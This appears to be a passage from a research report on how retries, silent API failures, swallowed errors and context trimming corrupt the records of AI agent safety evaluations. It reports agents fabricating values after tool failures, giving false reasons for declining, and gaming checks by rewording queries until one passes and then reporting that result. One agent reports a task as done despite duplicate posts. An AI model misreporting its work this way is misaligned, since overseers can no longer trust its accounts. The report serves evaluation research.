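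Inspect keeps more detailed records of failed calls than most frameworks do. Besides the number of retries, it saves the raw request and response for every model call that ends in an error and for the first few calls to each model, according to UK AISI's documentation on Inspect logs. A separate command lists every failed web request from the latest run. But the recorded working time covers only the successful attempt, so evaluators have to compare timestamps to find out how long the agent was stalled.

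Inspect can also rerun a whole sample (its term for one run of a task) after an error. This is off by default. When an evaluator turns it on, the log keeps the errors that caused the reruns.

Refusals have their own retry settings. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect's basic agent, `react`, does not retry them, while its `deepagent` retries up to three times. The same model can therefore have different refusal rates with two agents from the same evaluation software. Inspect shows a running count of refusals during an evaluation, but it logs each one as a warning only if the evaluator turns this on.

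### How retries can erase refusals

Suppose a model receives a harmful request that it could carry out with a tool call. It complies 50% of the time, refuses 40% and gives an unreadable reply 10%. The framework accepts any tool call and retries anything else, for a maximum of three attempts. Assume for now that the attempts are independent.

Out of 1,000 runs, 500 comply on the first attempt. The framework retries the other 500, and 250 of those comply. Of the 250 that go to a third attempt, 125 comply, 100 refuse and 25 are unreadable. The final record has 875 compliant runs (87.5%) and 100 refusals (10%). The model refused in 700 of its 1,750 replies, but a trace that keeps only the last attempt of each run contains 100 of those refusals.

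If *c* is the chance of compliance on one attempt, the chance of recording compliance within *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*.

The distortion is proportionally larger for rare behaviour. A model that complies 5% of the time appears to comply 14.3% of the time after three attempts, almost three times its real rate.

This can happen without anyone deciding to retry refusals. A framework that requires every reply to contain a structured answer may treat a refusal in ordinary prose as a parsing error. LangChain's component for detecting refusals has to check for refusals that fail to parse because the developer required a particular format. A framework may also add a message telling the model to return a valid answer, which a model that has just refused could interpret as pressure to comply. The attempts would then not be independent, so the real figure could be above or below 87.5%.

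Retrying only the unreadable replies distorts the results much less. With the same numbers, the final record would have 555 compliant runs, 444 refusals and one unreadable reply. The ratio of compliance to refusal would be five to four, the same as on the first attempt.

Assuming independence also hides differences between prompts. A compliance rate of 50% could mean that the model complies with each request half the time, or that it always complies with half of the requests and never with the rest. In the second case, retries would change nothing. If attempts are independent for each prompt but the prompts differ, three attempts can raise an average compliance rate of 50% to at most 87.5%.

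Real models seem to fall somewhere in between. Earlier research reviewed in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that they frequently switch between refusing and complying with the same harmful prompt. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with tools, repeated its scenarios and found that, for every model, the number of scenarios with at least one failure rose as the number of runs grew. That number cannot fall as runs are added, but it would have stayed flat if each model always behaved the same way in a given scenario.

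An evaluator can measure how much a model's replies to the same prompt vary before deciding how much retries matter. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) takes 20 replies to each prompt under different random settings and sorts them into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Its stability index is the share of replies in the largest group, and a prompt counts as unstable if that share is below 80%. Retries would distort the results most on prompts where refusal and compliance are both common.

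### When failures count as safe

The opposite error occurs when a framework gives up and the evaluation software treats the missing action as good behaviour. Suppose the same model, without retries, complies in 500 of 1,000 runs, refuses in 400 and gives an unreadable reply in 100. If the software stores unreadable replies as "no action" and the grader counts those as safe, the model appears safe in 50% of runs, although it refused in only 40%.

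The mistake is worse if the unreadable replies were failed attempts to comply. A harmful tool call may be long and contain many unusual characters, which makes it easier to garble than a one-sentence refusal. If all 100 unreadable replies were garbled tool calls, the model tried to comply in 60% of runs, but the test recorded 50%.

Long outages can have a larger effect, because retries don't help until the service recovers. Suppose a model takes harmful actions in 50% of runs when the service is working. If an outage stops 30% of runs before the model answers, whatever the request, the test records harmful actions in only 35% of runs and counts the other 65% as safe. Another laboratory that ran the same test on the same model without an outage would report 50%.

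By default, when LangChain's model-retry component runs out of attempts, it returns the error details as an "AIMessage", the type of message that normally holds the model's own words. Because the message contains no tool call, the agent loop could treat it as a final answer and end the run as if nothing had failed. A grader that checks only whether the backups survived would then pass the run, even though the model never wrote the final reply.

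According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect by default gives no score to a sample that fails with an error, and the first such error stops the whole evaluation. An optional setting scores these samples on whatever the agent had done before the error. That suits a test of ability in which a crash should count as failure, but in a safety test it could score a crash as a pass.

### The timeout that hides a deletion

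In the cases so far, the record is wrong about what the model said, but retrying a tool call can make the record wrong about what happened to the server.

Suppose the model uses a tool to delete a backup, and the tool runs `rm /srv/backups/monday.tar`. The server deletes the file, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The request times out, so the framework runs the command again. This time `rm` returns a "No such file" error. If the framework keeps only the last result, the trace contains a request followed by an error, and a grader looking for a completed deletion finds none. The model receives the same misleading error and may tell the user that there was no Monday backup, which a reviewer reading the transcript would have no reason to doubt.

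An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file is idempotent because the file is gone whether the command runs once or twice. But the second command returns an error, so a retry that does no harm on the server can still make the record false, for example by showing a successful deletion as a failure.

Sending a payment or publishing a post is not idempotent, so repeating it does further harm. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to an operation and reuses on every attempt. The receiving service stores the outcome under that key. If the key arrives again, the service returns the stored outcome without repeating the operation. With such a key, the second attempt in the deletion example would return the original confirmation, and the trace would be correct.

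The caller has to create the key before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry. According to the post on tianpan.co, the most common mistake is generating a new key for each retry, which makes every attempt look like a new operation. The service should reject a request that reuses a key with different contents. It also needs to mark operations that are still in progress, because a model's reply can take longer than 30 seconds and a retry may arrive before the reply is finished.

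Engineers designed these keys for programs that repeat a request exactly, but a model might not. Suppose the framework runs the command to delete Monday's backup, then crashes before saving the model's reply. It restarts from the previous step and samples a new reply, which this time is to delete Tuesday's backup. If the framework builds the key from the tool's name and arguments, the new command gets a new key and runs. Both backups are then gone, but the trace contains only one of the two decisions. The post therefore recommends separate keys for the model's reply and the resulting action, so that the restarted framework can retrieve the stored first reply instead of sampling another.

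Some frameworks instead show the timeout to the model and let it decide whether to repeat the action. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested how well models make this choice on four synthetic software-engineering tasks. It scored each decision in every situation consistent with what the model had seen, including those where the action had gone through and those where it hadn't, so a model could not score well with a guess that was right in only one case.

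Small changes in wording had large effects on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which had a valid key and an extra one. It reused the valid key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt described the extra key as a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the description was "Alternative key string". With further phrasings of each type, it did so in 27 of 120 and 113 of 120 decisions, respectively. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 chose correctly all 40 times, so a framework's choice of label could make one model look careless with other people's money and leave another unaffected.

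A sensible precaution is to check whether an action happened before repeating it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that this significantly reduced duplicate actions in every setting tested. The check can still fail if the original action is only delayed. In one trace from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and the tool timed out. The model listed the account's recent posts before publishing again. The original request then went through at the 90-second mark, leaving two posts, and the agent reported that it had completed the task. A grader that counted posts would have detected the duplicate but not the model's check before retrying.

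### Bugs in the retry code

Even a framework with a reasonable retry policy may not carry it out correctly. In *If At First You Don’t Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024) studied 70 reports of retry bugs in eight open-source Java systems for storing and processing data. They searched the projects' issue trackers for words such as "retry" and "resubmit", and kept reports from 2018 to 2023 that the developers had accepted as valid and had fixed or written a patch for.

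The retry policy was at fault in 48 of the 70 cases (69%). Of these, 25 were errors in whether the software retried, and 23 were errors in when or how often it did. The other 22 cases (31%) involved a broken retry mechanism, such as one that failed to clean up after the previous attempt or lost track of which jobs were running. The two categories overlap slightly, because eight of the 25 cases about whether to retry involved a retry mechanism that was missing or disabled.

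Several of the bugs would mislead an evaluator if they occurred in an agent framework. One part of Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets, kept repeating requests after the server had denied permission, because other code had wrapped the denial in a more general error. An agent framework with this bug could make a model seem to have tried repeatedly to break a rule when it had tried only once. Another component counted each retry twice and stopped at half the configured number, so an evaluator who relied on the settings file would have gotten the number of attempts wrong. In the HBase database, a failed step left behind files that made every later attempt fail too.

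Ordinary tests seldom catch these bugs because temporary errors seldom occur during a test, so Stoica and colleagues built a tool called Wasabi to cause them. It uses conventional code analysis and GPT-4 to find places where a program might retry, then reruns the project's existing tests with errors inserted there. It inserts each error either once, to check whether the program recovers properly, or 100 times, to check whether it ever stops retrying. Wasabi also searches the source code directly for missing retry limits, missing delays between retries and inconsistent retry policies.

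On a slightly different set of eight applications, Wasabi reported 191 problems, and the researchers confirmed 109 as real bugs. Of these, 96 concerned timing or limits, eight concerned whether to retry, and only five concerned how the program carried out the retry. That last kind made up a much larger share of the 70 bug reports, which suggests that the tool is better at finding endless loops than damaged state. Neither set of figures gives the share of all retries that go wrong. Still, inserting one error and watching the recovery would be an easy check on an agent framework before a safety test.

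### When retries are justified

Evaluators have good reasons to allow retries. A long agent run may involve a hundred model requests. If each has an independent 1% chance of a temporary fault, about 63% of runs will have at least one, and discarding them would waste most of the test. With one retry per request, only about 1% of runs would still fail. Discarding runs can also bias the sample toward short ones.

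This argument works when the fault is unrelated to what the model was going to write. The clearest example is a connection that fails before the request leaves the machine. Inspect retries the opening of a connection separately from the request itself, which UK AISI describes as safe even for non-idempotent operations. Retrying after a rate limit is usually safe too, because the provider rejects the request before it reaches the model.

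Retrying attempts that exceed a time limit can bias a test's results. UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* documents an optional time limit after which the framework abandons an attempt and tries again. Suppose a model refuses half the time and complies half the time, and its refusals are quick but half of its compliant replies exceed the limit. Each attempt then has a 50% chance of producing a refusal, a 25% chance of compliance and a 25% chance of a timeout. If the framework retries until it gets a reply, it records compliance in a third of runs instead of half.

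UK AISI warns of the same problem when Inspect reruns whole samples. If a bug affects only certain inputs, those inputs get extra chances to succeed. AISI advises evaluators to compare the results of retried samples with the rest. A difference wouldn't prove that the retries caused it, since harder tasks may fail more often, but it would identify runs worth reading. Evaluators should count runs in which every retry fails as invalid and report invalid runs separately.

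The other defence is that deployed agents retry too, which holds if the evaluator is judging a product and the test uses that product's own retry policy. If customers receive a framework that asks up to three times when the model refuses, 87.5% is the correct compliance rate for that product, and a test without retries would make it look safer than it is. The same figure would be wrong for the model alone, or for a product that accepts the first refusal.

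An evaluator who saves every attempt can measure both the model's rate and the product's rate. In the example of 1,000 runs, the first attempts give a rate of 50% for the model, and the final outcomes give a rate of 87.5% for the product.

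## Errors that come back as normal results

A framework retries only when it receives a signal that an attempt has failed. If a tool returns a wrong result that looks normal, the framework accepts it, the retry count stays at zero and the trace shows a successful tool call. An error can turn into a normal-looking result in three places. A service may report success after answering a different question. The framework may catch an exception, the signal a program raises when something goes wrong, and continue with a default value. Or the model may receive the error and write a plausible account that incorporates it.

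### Services that answer a different question

Many tools that agents use are APIs, interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. A web API attaches a status code to each reply. The code 200 means success, but it does not guarantee that the service interpreted the request correctly.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows this with four calls to a commercial service that finds people by job and employer. A search for the job level "vp" at companies of "51,200" employees, the service's format for 51 to 200, found 28,417 people. With "vice_president" in place of "vp", it found nobody. With the size written as "51-200", it found 160,884 people, the same number as a search with no size filter, so the service had evidently ignored the filter. All four calls returned the success code 200 and no error message.

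To find out what predicts such failures, Li and colleagues sent 219 slightly wrong requests that a model might plausibly write to services from 27 vendors. For each setting, they compared a call that left it out, a call with a valid value and a call with the altered value. If the altered call returned the same results as the call without the setting, the service had ignored the altered value. When the service's published description gave the accepted values in a form that software can check, all 111 wrong requests returned an error. When the description gave them only in prose, 44 of 61 wrong requests failed silently.

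All the requests went through Monid, a company that resells access to many services. All four authors are affiliated with it. Monid's software rejected some of the bad requests before they reached a vendor, and the study counted those rejections as honest errors. The perfect score therefore shows what automatic checking can achieve, not how the vendors would have behaved without it. Such checking is often impossible, because in 2,501 public API descriptions only 15.2% of the parameters had any limit that software could check.

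Li and colleagues also gave twelve models ordinary tasks that used these services. After a silent failure, the models noticed the problem in 12% of cases and repaired it in none. In 41% they told the user that something did not exist when it did, and in 12% they invented a figure. The models chose a wrong word in 88 of 88 attempts when the documentation only gave examples of the accepted words, but in 0 of 89 when it listed all of them in machine-readable form.

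Free public services also return wrong results without an error. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs and found silent faults in 11. Ten of them ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection. The worst case was ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, which returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct count. Of the 14 APIs they could test for missing records, six returned fewer than requested without an error. Three APIs dropped a filter because its value contained a typo.

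These faults occur only when a mistake triggers them. In a later test on nine of the APIs, unprotected agents with correct documentation answered 92.1% of questions correctly. When the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation, the agents gave a wrong count 89.8% of the time.

### The count identity

When an API fails to apply a filter, the count it returns looks like any other, so inspecting the reply cannot reveal the fault. Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, a program in the agent framework that sends the API extra queries and checks whether the answers are consistent with each other.

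Suppose a catalogue holds 120 lung samples, 45 human and 75 non-human. The agent queries the number of human lung samples, and the framework then queries the number of non-human lung samples and the total number of lung samples. A working service returns 45, 75 and 120, and 45 + 75 = 120. A service that ignores the species filter returns 120 for all three queries. Since 120 + 120 does not equal 120, the check shows that the agent's count is unreliable.

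In general, let *N*(*F*) be the count that the service returns for a filter *F*. Pick one condition *C* from the filter and let *F*′ be the filter without it. If the service applies its filters correctly, then

*N*(*F*) + *N*(*F*′ and not *C*) = *N*(*F*′).

Testing a single condition isn't enough. Suppose the service handles species correctly but ignores the tissue filter, and the whole catalogue has 400 samples, 150 of them human. The three queries that test species then return 150, 250 and 400, which add up, although the right answer is still 45. The fault shows only when the framework tests the tissue condition by querying for human samples that are not lung and for all human samples. Both queries return 150, as the original query for human lung samples did, so the lung and non-lung counts add up to 300 instead of 150. SilentGuard therefore repeats the test for every condition, which takes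 two extra queries for each.

When the answer is a list, the framework can check that every record meets the filter and that none appears twice. When an API publishes a list of its parameters, the framework can also reject any request that uses an unlisted name.

### Agents that repeat a number they doubt

Dip and colleagues tested these checks on a local catalogue of 400 made-up records. Each of 36 tasks asked how many records met two or three conditions. The researchers inserted six kinds of fault into the server, such as dropping the last filter or never reporting more than five records. The faults recurred on every call, so repeating a request could not help. Seven models with publicly available weights gave these results:

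| Protection | Wrong counts in runs with a silent fault |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0% |
| Every request sent twice | 74.4% |
| Checklist that tells the model to inspect each result | 72.3% |
| Judge model sees the extra queries and advises the agent | 71.2% |
| Judge model sees the extra queries and the framework blocks what it flags | 6.1% |
| Warning from the count check | 70.1% |
| Same warning, with permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
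| SilentGuard withholds the value | 1.7% |

The judge flagged 82.4% of the runs that had a fault and 13.9% of those that had none. In 77.4% of the runs it flagged, the agent reported the suspect count anyway. The agents did take some notice of such flags, since their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

The agents may have assumed that the task required a number. Telling them they could say that the count could not be determined cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%, though rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. With similar permission but no evidence of a fault, 73.3% of answers were wrong, so the models needed both the permission and the evidence. In a test of honesty, an evaluator whose prompt requires a figure may therefore record a confident falsehood from a model that would have admitted its doubt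 if the prompt had allowed it.

Blocking also depends on how much evidence the judge has. When the judge was given only the reply, without the extra queries, 70.8% of the counts were still wrong, even though the framework blocked everything the judge flagged. The framework also has to remove the bad number. In a variant that rejected unchecked answers but left the number visible, 8.8% of the counts were wrong, partly because agents kept changing the query until a version passed the check, then reported that version's count as the answer to the original question.

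More capable models also made this error. Without protection, three versions of GPT-5.6 reported a wrong count in 59.0% to 89.4% of faulted runs, with GPT-5.6 Sol the highest. A warning alone lowered Sol's rate to 11.3%, but the other two stayed above 50%. Telling the models to run the check themselves reduced the average rate of wrong counts to 4.5%, but correct answers on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly declined to answer. With SilentGuard, all three were wrong in at most 1.4% of faulted runs and answered 98.1% of the fault-free tasks correctly.

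### The price of withholding

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by withholding answers. In the faulted runs, the seven open models said in 95.8% of cases that the count could not be determined, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some of the withheld counts were right. For example, one of the six faults made the server ignore the word "not", which broke the extra queries but left many of the original answers intact.

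Agents recovered better when they had a way to get the correct answer. On the nine real APIs with slightly wrong documentation, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. The count identity contributed little to this improvement. Rejecting parameter names that the API does not list was enough on its own to reduce wrong answers to 21.0%, because agents could see from the rejection that their request needed fixing.

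The identity tests whether a service's answers are consistent with each other, so it can miss false answers that still add up. For example, if the filter for "human" also matches ten samples labelled "humanized mouse", the service returns 55 human and 65 non-human lung samples, which still total 120. After settling the design, Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the check on them without a model. The check reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and it also reduced correct answers from 38.9% to 19.0%. When a server was built to return false but consistent counts, the check caught 2.8% of them.

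It can also reject a correct count. If five of the 120 lung samples have no recorded species, a service may leave them out of both groups, which then add up to 115 (45 + 70) instead of 120. Totals that change between queries cause the same problem.

A version that repaired the number automatically, by recomputing the count another way, got 57.3% right on the faults the researchers had designed it for. On the six new kinds of fault, however, it released 49 wrong counts marked as verified. These would cause an evaluator more trouble than a blank, because people are less likely to recheck a count that is marked as verified.

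Withholding a value also changes the agent under test, because the model receives a different context and may behave differently. To study the original agent, an evaluator could run the extra queries, hide the results from the agent, and use them only to mark the runs in which a tool gave a bad answer.

### Exceptions that become defaults

Even when a service reports a fault correctly, an agent framework may lose the error message. Suppose the framework looks up which folders are off limits and the lookup fails. If the code catches the exception and returns an empty list, every folder appears to be open. Nothing crashes, and the trace shows what looks like a normal result.

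Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes several such cases in a personal-assistant system that had been running since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs and models from eight providers. The system included a program that audited the rest of it. The audit summary counted only checks with the status "fail", but checks that crashed had the status "error", so the audit reported no problems while some of its checks were broken. Wu later found 67 checks whose code was in a field that the audit program did not read. For months, the program had run an empty line of code in place of each check and recorded a pass. A grader with this bug would pass every agent, regardless of what the agent did.

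An error can also lose information about its cause as it passes between programs. In one case, an evening digest failed for two days with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because daytime jobs had used up a backup provider's free quota. The provider's reply included this explanation, but one program wrapped the reply in a general 502 error, the next did not read the text inside, and the last passed on only the code and its standard name. An evaluator who saw only the final message could not tell a spent quota from a broken server, although a spent quota would affect every later run until it renewed.

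In another case, the call to a model failed and the system used a simple text filter instead. The filter sent out leftover headings as if they were a weekly review, and the status file recorded that a model had written them. The result looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

Frameworks differ in which errors they return as normal results. According to *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a model that calls a tool by the wrong name can crash LangChain or OpenAI's Codex, while Gemini CLI and CrewAI return an error message as ordinary output. An empty reply from the model usually crashes CrewAI and LangChain, but Gemini CLI more often shows the user a message. Differences in crash rates between frameworks are therefore weak evidence of how often the models made mistakes.

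Some programs discard the error and retry. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines a planner that ignores every failure to parse the model's plan and keeps calling the model until a plan parses. If the trace shows only the accepted plan, the evaluator cannot know what the rejected plans contained.

### How common framework bugs are

Two studies show some of what goes wrong in widely used frameworks. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) analysed 409 fixed bugs. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,669 bug reports, whether or not the bugs had been fixed, and compared a smaller random sample with bugs in deep-learning software.

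| | Zhang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues, comparison sample |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, SmolAgents | LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen |
| Sample | 409 fixed bugs | 250 reports from each framework |
| Main symptoms | Crash or error 54%; failure to initialize 11%; unexpected output 10% | Incorrect functionality 76%; build failure 9%; crash 5.5% |
| Main causes | General programming faults 52%; faults specific to agents 22%; documentation 12%; dependencies and environment 11% | Misconfiguration 19%; misuse of the framework's interface 14%; incompatible interface versions 12%; errors in storing or passing on data 11%; failure to parse model output 9% |

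Much of the gap between the two crash figures, 54% and 5.5%, probably comes from definitions. Zhang and colleagues count any exception that the framework raises, while Zhu and colleagues count a crash only if the program fails to start, stops unexpectedly or can no longer do its main job. A bug that prints an error message while the program keeps running could fall under "crash or error" in one study and "incorrect functionality" in the other. Zhu and colleagues describe the bugs in their sample as often silent, but their 76% may include many faults that came with a message, so it doesn't measure how many bugs were silent.

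The categories in Zhang and colleagues' study allow a more cautious estimate. In 116 of the 409 bugs, or 28%, the symptom was a wrong output, a wrong internal state, steps in the wrong order, an ignored setting or a faulty trace, with no mention of an exception. Some of these would be obvious to a user. The ignored settings (14 bugs, 3.4%) and faulty traces (12 bugs, 2.9%) are the most troubling for an evaluator, who relies on the settings file to know what ran and the trace to know what happened.

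In one of the trace bugs, AutoGen's log of a model call left out the tools available to the model. In another report, a developer using CrewAI had chosen a model from a company other than OpenAI, but CrewAI silently used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for planning. The developer found out because the call to OpenAI failed without an API key. An evaluator with a key configured would have seen no error and attributed the plans to the wrong model.

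Developers include tests less often with fixes to these parts of the software than with fixes to other parts. The code that connects frameworks to models had the most bugs, a quarter of the total, but only 47% of its fixes came with a test. The figure was 31% for the layer that includes monitoring and 66% for the code that coordinates agents.

Neither study measures how often a run goes wrong. A bug that affects thousands of people may produce one report or fifty, and people can only report bugs they notice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data exclude silent and unreported failures. In the sample from Zhu and colleagues, faulty exception handling caused only 0.1% of the bugs. It may be rare, or it may be underreported because a user who receives a believable default value sees nothing to report. The five annotators in the Zhu study also agreed only moderately on symptoms, with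 a kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### Models that explain the error away

Sometimes the service and the framework both pass on evidence of a fault, and the model has to decide how to interpret it. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this decision in isolation in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They invented internal company systems and asked for exact values, such as an account balance, that a model could get only by calling a tool. The tool never returned a usable value. In two of the eight kinds of failure, the reply was marked "status: error". In the other six, it was marked "status: ok", but the value was missing, out of date, scrambled or blacked out.

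The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value without a warning, or if it declined and gave a false reason, such as a policy that did not exist. Their main results cover 688 questions put to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted to base its answer on the value the tool returned. When the tool's reply contained an error message, none of the answers were dishonest. When the tool's reply indicated success, the rate ranged from 3.5% for text cut off before the value to 45.3% for a value replaced by "[REDACTED]". The overall rate was 14.1%.

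None of the nine frameworks whose prompts Sethi and colleagues examined told the model what to do when a tool fails. Adding a sentence that required the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had worked cut the rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. These percentages may not hold for current models, since Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025. A larger model of the same family labelled the answers, and its labels may be imperfect, but the contrast between reported and unreported errors is large enough that labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain it.

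*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found invented answers in 6% to 26% of faulted runs, depending on the agent. Cut-off data had the highest rate, 38.3%, although it was the least harmful of the falsely successful replies in Sethi and colleagues' experiment. The two results are compatible because the data was cut differently. Sethi and colleagues cut the text before the value, so the model could see that it had no answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* gave its agents a partial table that looked complete. One agent added up half the rows and reported total revenue "across all rows" as 32,000.00, when the true figure was 48,750. When access was denied outright, agents honestly reported the failure 78.1% of the time.

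The label "fabrication" covers three cases that an evaluator testing honesty should treat differently. A model might make up a bank balance with no basis, copy out a scrambled value as if it were a balance, or correctly add up a table that someone else cut in half. In the last case, the model's fault, if any, is that it did not check whether the table was complete.

### The invented crisis

One incident in Wu's system passed through all three places. A nightly job collected material from about 290 notes, asked a model to pick out the important signals and then asked it to connect them. One night a malformed character in text copied from the web cut a request short, and the program that connects the system to its providers rejected it with a 400 error. The job's logging function wrote its messages to the same channel as the data instead of a separate one meant for diagnostics, so the next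 program saved "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if it were a signal from the notes.

The model then received error messages where there should have been signals, with a request to find a pattern in them. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that did not exist, and the system sent this to the owner as part of the regular digest. The most important repair was to send the diagnostics to the right channel, which took three characters of code.

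Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible" and treats it as a step beyond gray failure, because the person at the end receives false evidence as well as no warning. The study covers 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which the system was failing while its automatic checks reported no problem. It sorts them by how the error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1, plus six smaller events | The production computer lacked a standard command, so a working tool seemed unavailable |
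| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A parser expected a fixed number of lines, the model left one out and every later field shifted |
| Errors swallowed or stripped of their cause | 5 | A spent quota became "Bad Gateway" |
| Fabrication | 4 | The invented crisis |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostics | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the shortest, the agent had saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, accidentally using a name the framework reserved for a control file. The notes switched on a mode in which the model answered every message with a fixed acknowledgement. Another program removed that acknowledgement before delivery, so the owner received nothing. A grader in a safety test would have seen an agent that did no harm for 13 hours.

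The 60-day failure involved backups to an external disk. The operating system was refusing access, and the tools Wu used to investigate hit the same restriction. They returned empty output, which was recorded as normal during the diagnosis. The investigation produced six wrong explanations before the operating system's log showed the refusals.

A person reading the system's output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. The system's 4,286 automatic tests and 827 other checks caught almost none, partly because a fault they caught would not have become a silent incident. A review of the first 15 incidents is more informative. The checks already in place could not have fully caught any of them, but in 13 cases the checks added afterwards would block at least half of the faults of the same class. Such checks are good at stopping known faults from recurring.

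The study follows one system on one computer. The system's owner and Claude, the AI model that helped build the system and write the paper, classified the incidents without independent annotators. The study omits failures that nobody had discovered by June, so 60 days is not an upper limit. Wu also concedes that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The percentages should not be applied to other systems, but the incidents show that a system can pass a large set of tests and still produce false output.

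### Silent errors in a safety verdict

In the server test with the protected backups, a silent error can make the agent look safer or more dangerous, depending on what the agent was going to use the information for.

| Fault | The agent looks safer | The agent looks more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| A service returns nothing because it does not know a word | A search for large files finds none, so the agent never has to choose what to delete | A search for protected backups finds none, so the agent deletes one |
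| A service ignores a filter | A search for protected files returns every file, so the agent deletes nothing | A search for temporary files returns the backups too, and the agent deletes them all |
| The framework replaces an error with a default | A failed command to delete a backup returns empty text, and the grader finds the backup intact | A failed permission check returns "allowed", and the agent goes ahead |
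| The framework ignores a setting or loses part of the trace | The trace leaves out a deletion | The framework offers a delete tool that the evaluator had switched off |
| The model invents an account | The agent reports that it checked the backups, although the check failed | The agent reports deleting a backup that is still there |

If a search wrongly returns no protected backups and the model then deletes one, the deletion is no more evidence that the model disregards rules than if a summary had left out the rule protecting the backup. An evaluator judging the model could exclude such a run, or score only whether the model should have checked further.

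Several recent benchmarks are designed not to count inaction as safety. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) marks a safety criterion as "not applicable" when the agent never reached the step that could have been unsafe, and reports how often this happened. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, separates safe refusals from "incapable" runs, in which an agent avoided harm by giving up or refusing unnecessarily. Incapable runs made up 12.5% of its 9,308 runs. The agents did harm in 6,015 runs, which is 64.6% of all runs, or 73.8% if incapable runs are excluded.

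Neither label shows why the agent stopped. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) warns that a safe result without a finished task may come from careful reasoning, a reflexive refusal or some other obstacle. For tasks it treats as possible, it requires proof that a permitted solution exists, and it classes an accidentally broken environment as a test defect. These checks exclude tasks that were broken from the start, but not runs in which a tool fails partway through.

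Labels for inaction also miss runs in which the agent acts on false information, because the agent reaches the risky step and finishes the task. To find those runs, an evaluator has to know what the tool should have returned. This is easier in a test than in ordinary use, because the evaluator usually built the environment and knows what it contains. If the server holds three protected backups and a search for them returns none, the evaluator can tell that the result is wrong even if the status code indicates success.

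## Context, memory and delegated work that the transcript leaves out

An evaluator who knows what a search should have returned can spot a false result, but to judge what the model did next, they also need to know what text was in its context at that moment. A transcript usually shows the whole conversation, but the context for any one model call may lack much of it or contain text that neither the user nor the model wrote.

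### How the context comes to differ

The simplest way to shorten a model's context is to drop old text. When an evaluator turns on compaction in Inspect, it runs by default once the context reaches 90% of the model's limit, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. One method drops the oldest fifth of the conversation. Another removes the model's reasoning from all but the latest turn and the results of all but the last three tool calls. Inspect keeps every message in its own history and shortens only the model's input. A reviewer may therefore find a warning in an early tool result, see the model act against it a hundred steps later and conclude that the model ignored it, when the warning was no longer in the model's context.

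Anthropic offers similar trimming on its own servers. According to its *Context editing* page, the server by default starts clearing once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and replaces all but the last three tool results with placeholders. The customer's program still holds the unedited conversation. Each response includes how much the server cleared, for example eight tool results and 50,000 tokens. The server clears the oldest results first, so an evaluator who saves these counts can work out roughly what the model had lost.

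Replacing the history with a summary, usually called compaction, loses more. An example in Anthropic's documentation shrinks a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand. If compaction starts while a tool call is waiting for its result, Anthropic's SDK removes the call before requesting the summary and leaves the model to repeat it if necessary. A model that had just called a tool to delete a backup might not repeat the call, and the remaining history would then contain no sign of it.

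Providers can also produce the summary on their own servers. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a block that the customer receives and sends with the next request. The customer can choose to keep recent turns word for word or supply a different summarising prompt. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that its documentation calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so the customer can see when compaction happened but can't check whether the summary kept a particular rule. Inspect's recommended setting uses the provider's compaction where it exists, so an evaluator testing an OpenAI model may get an unreadable summary unless they choose Inspect's own summariser.

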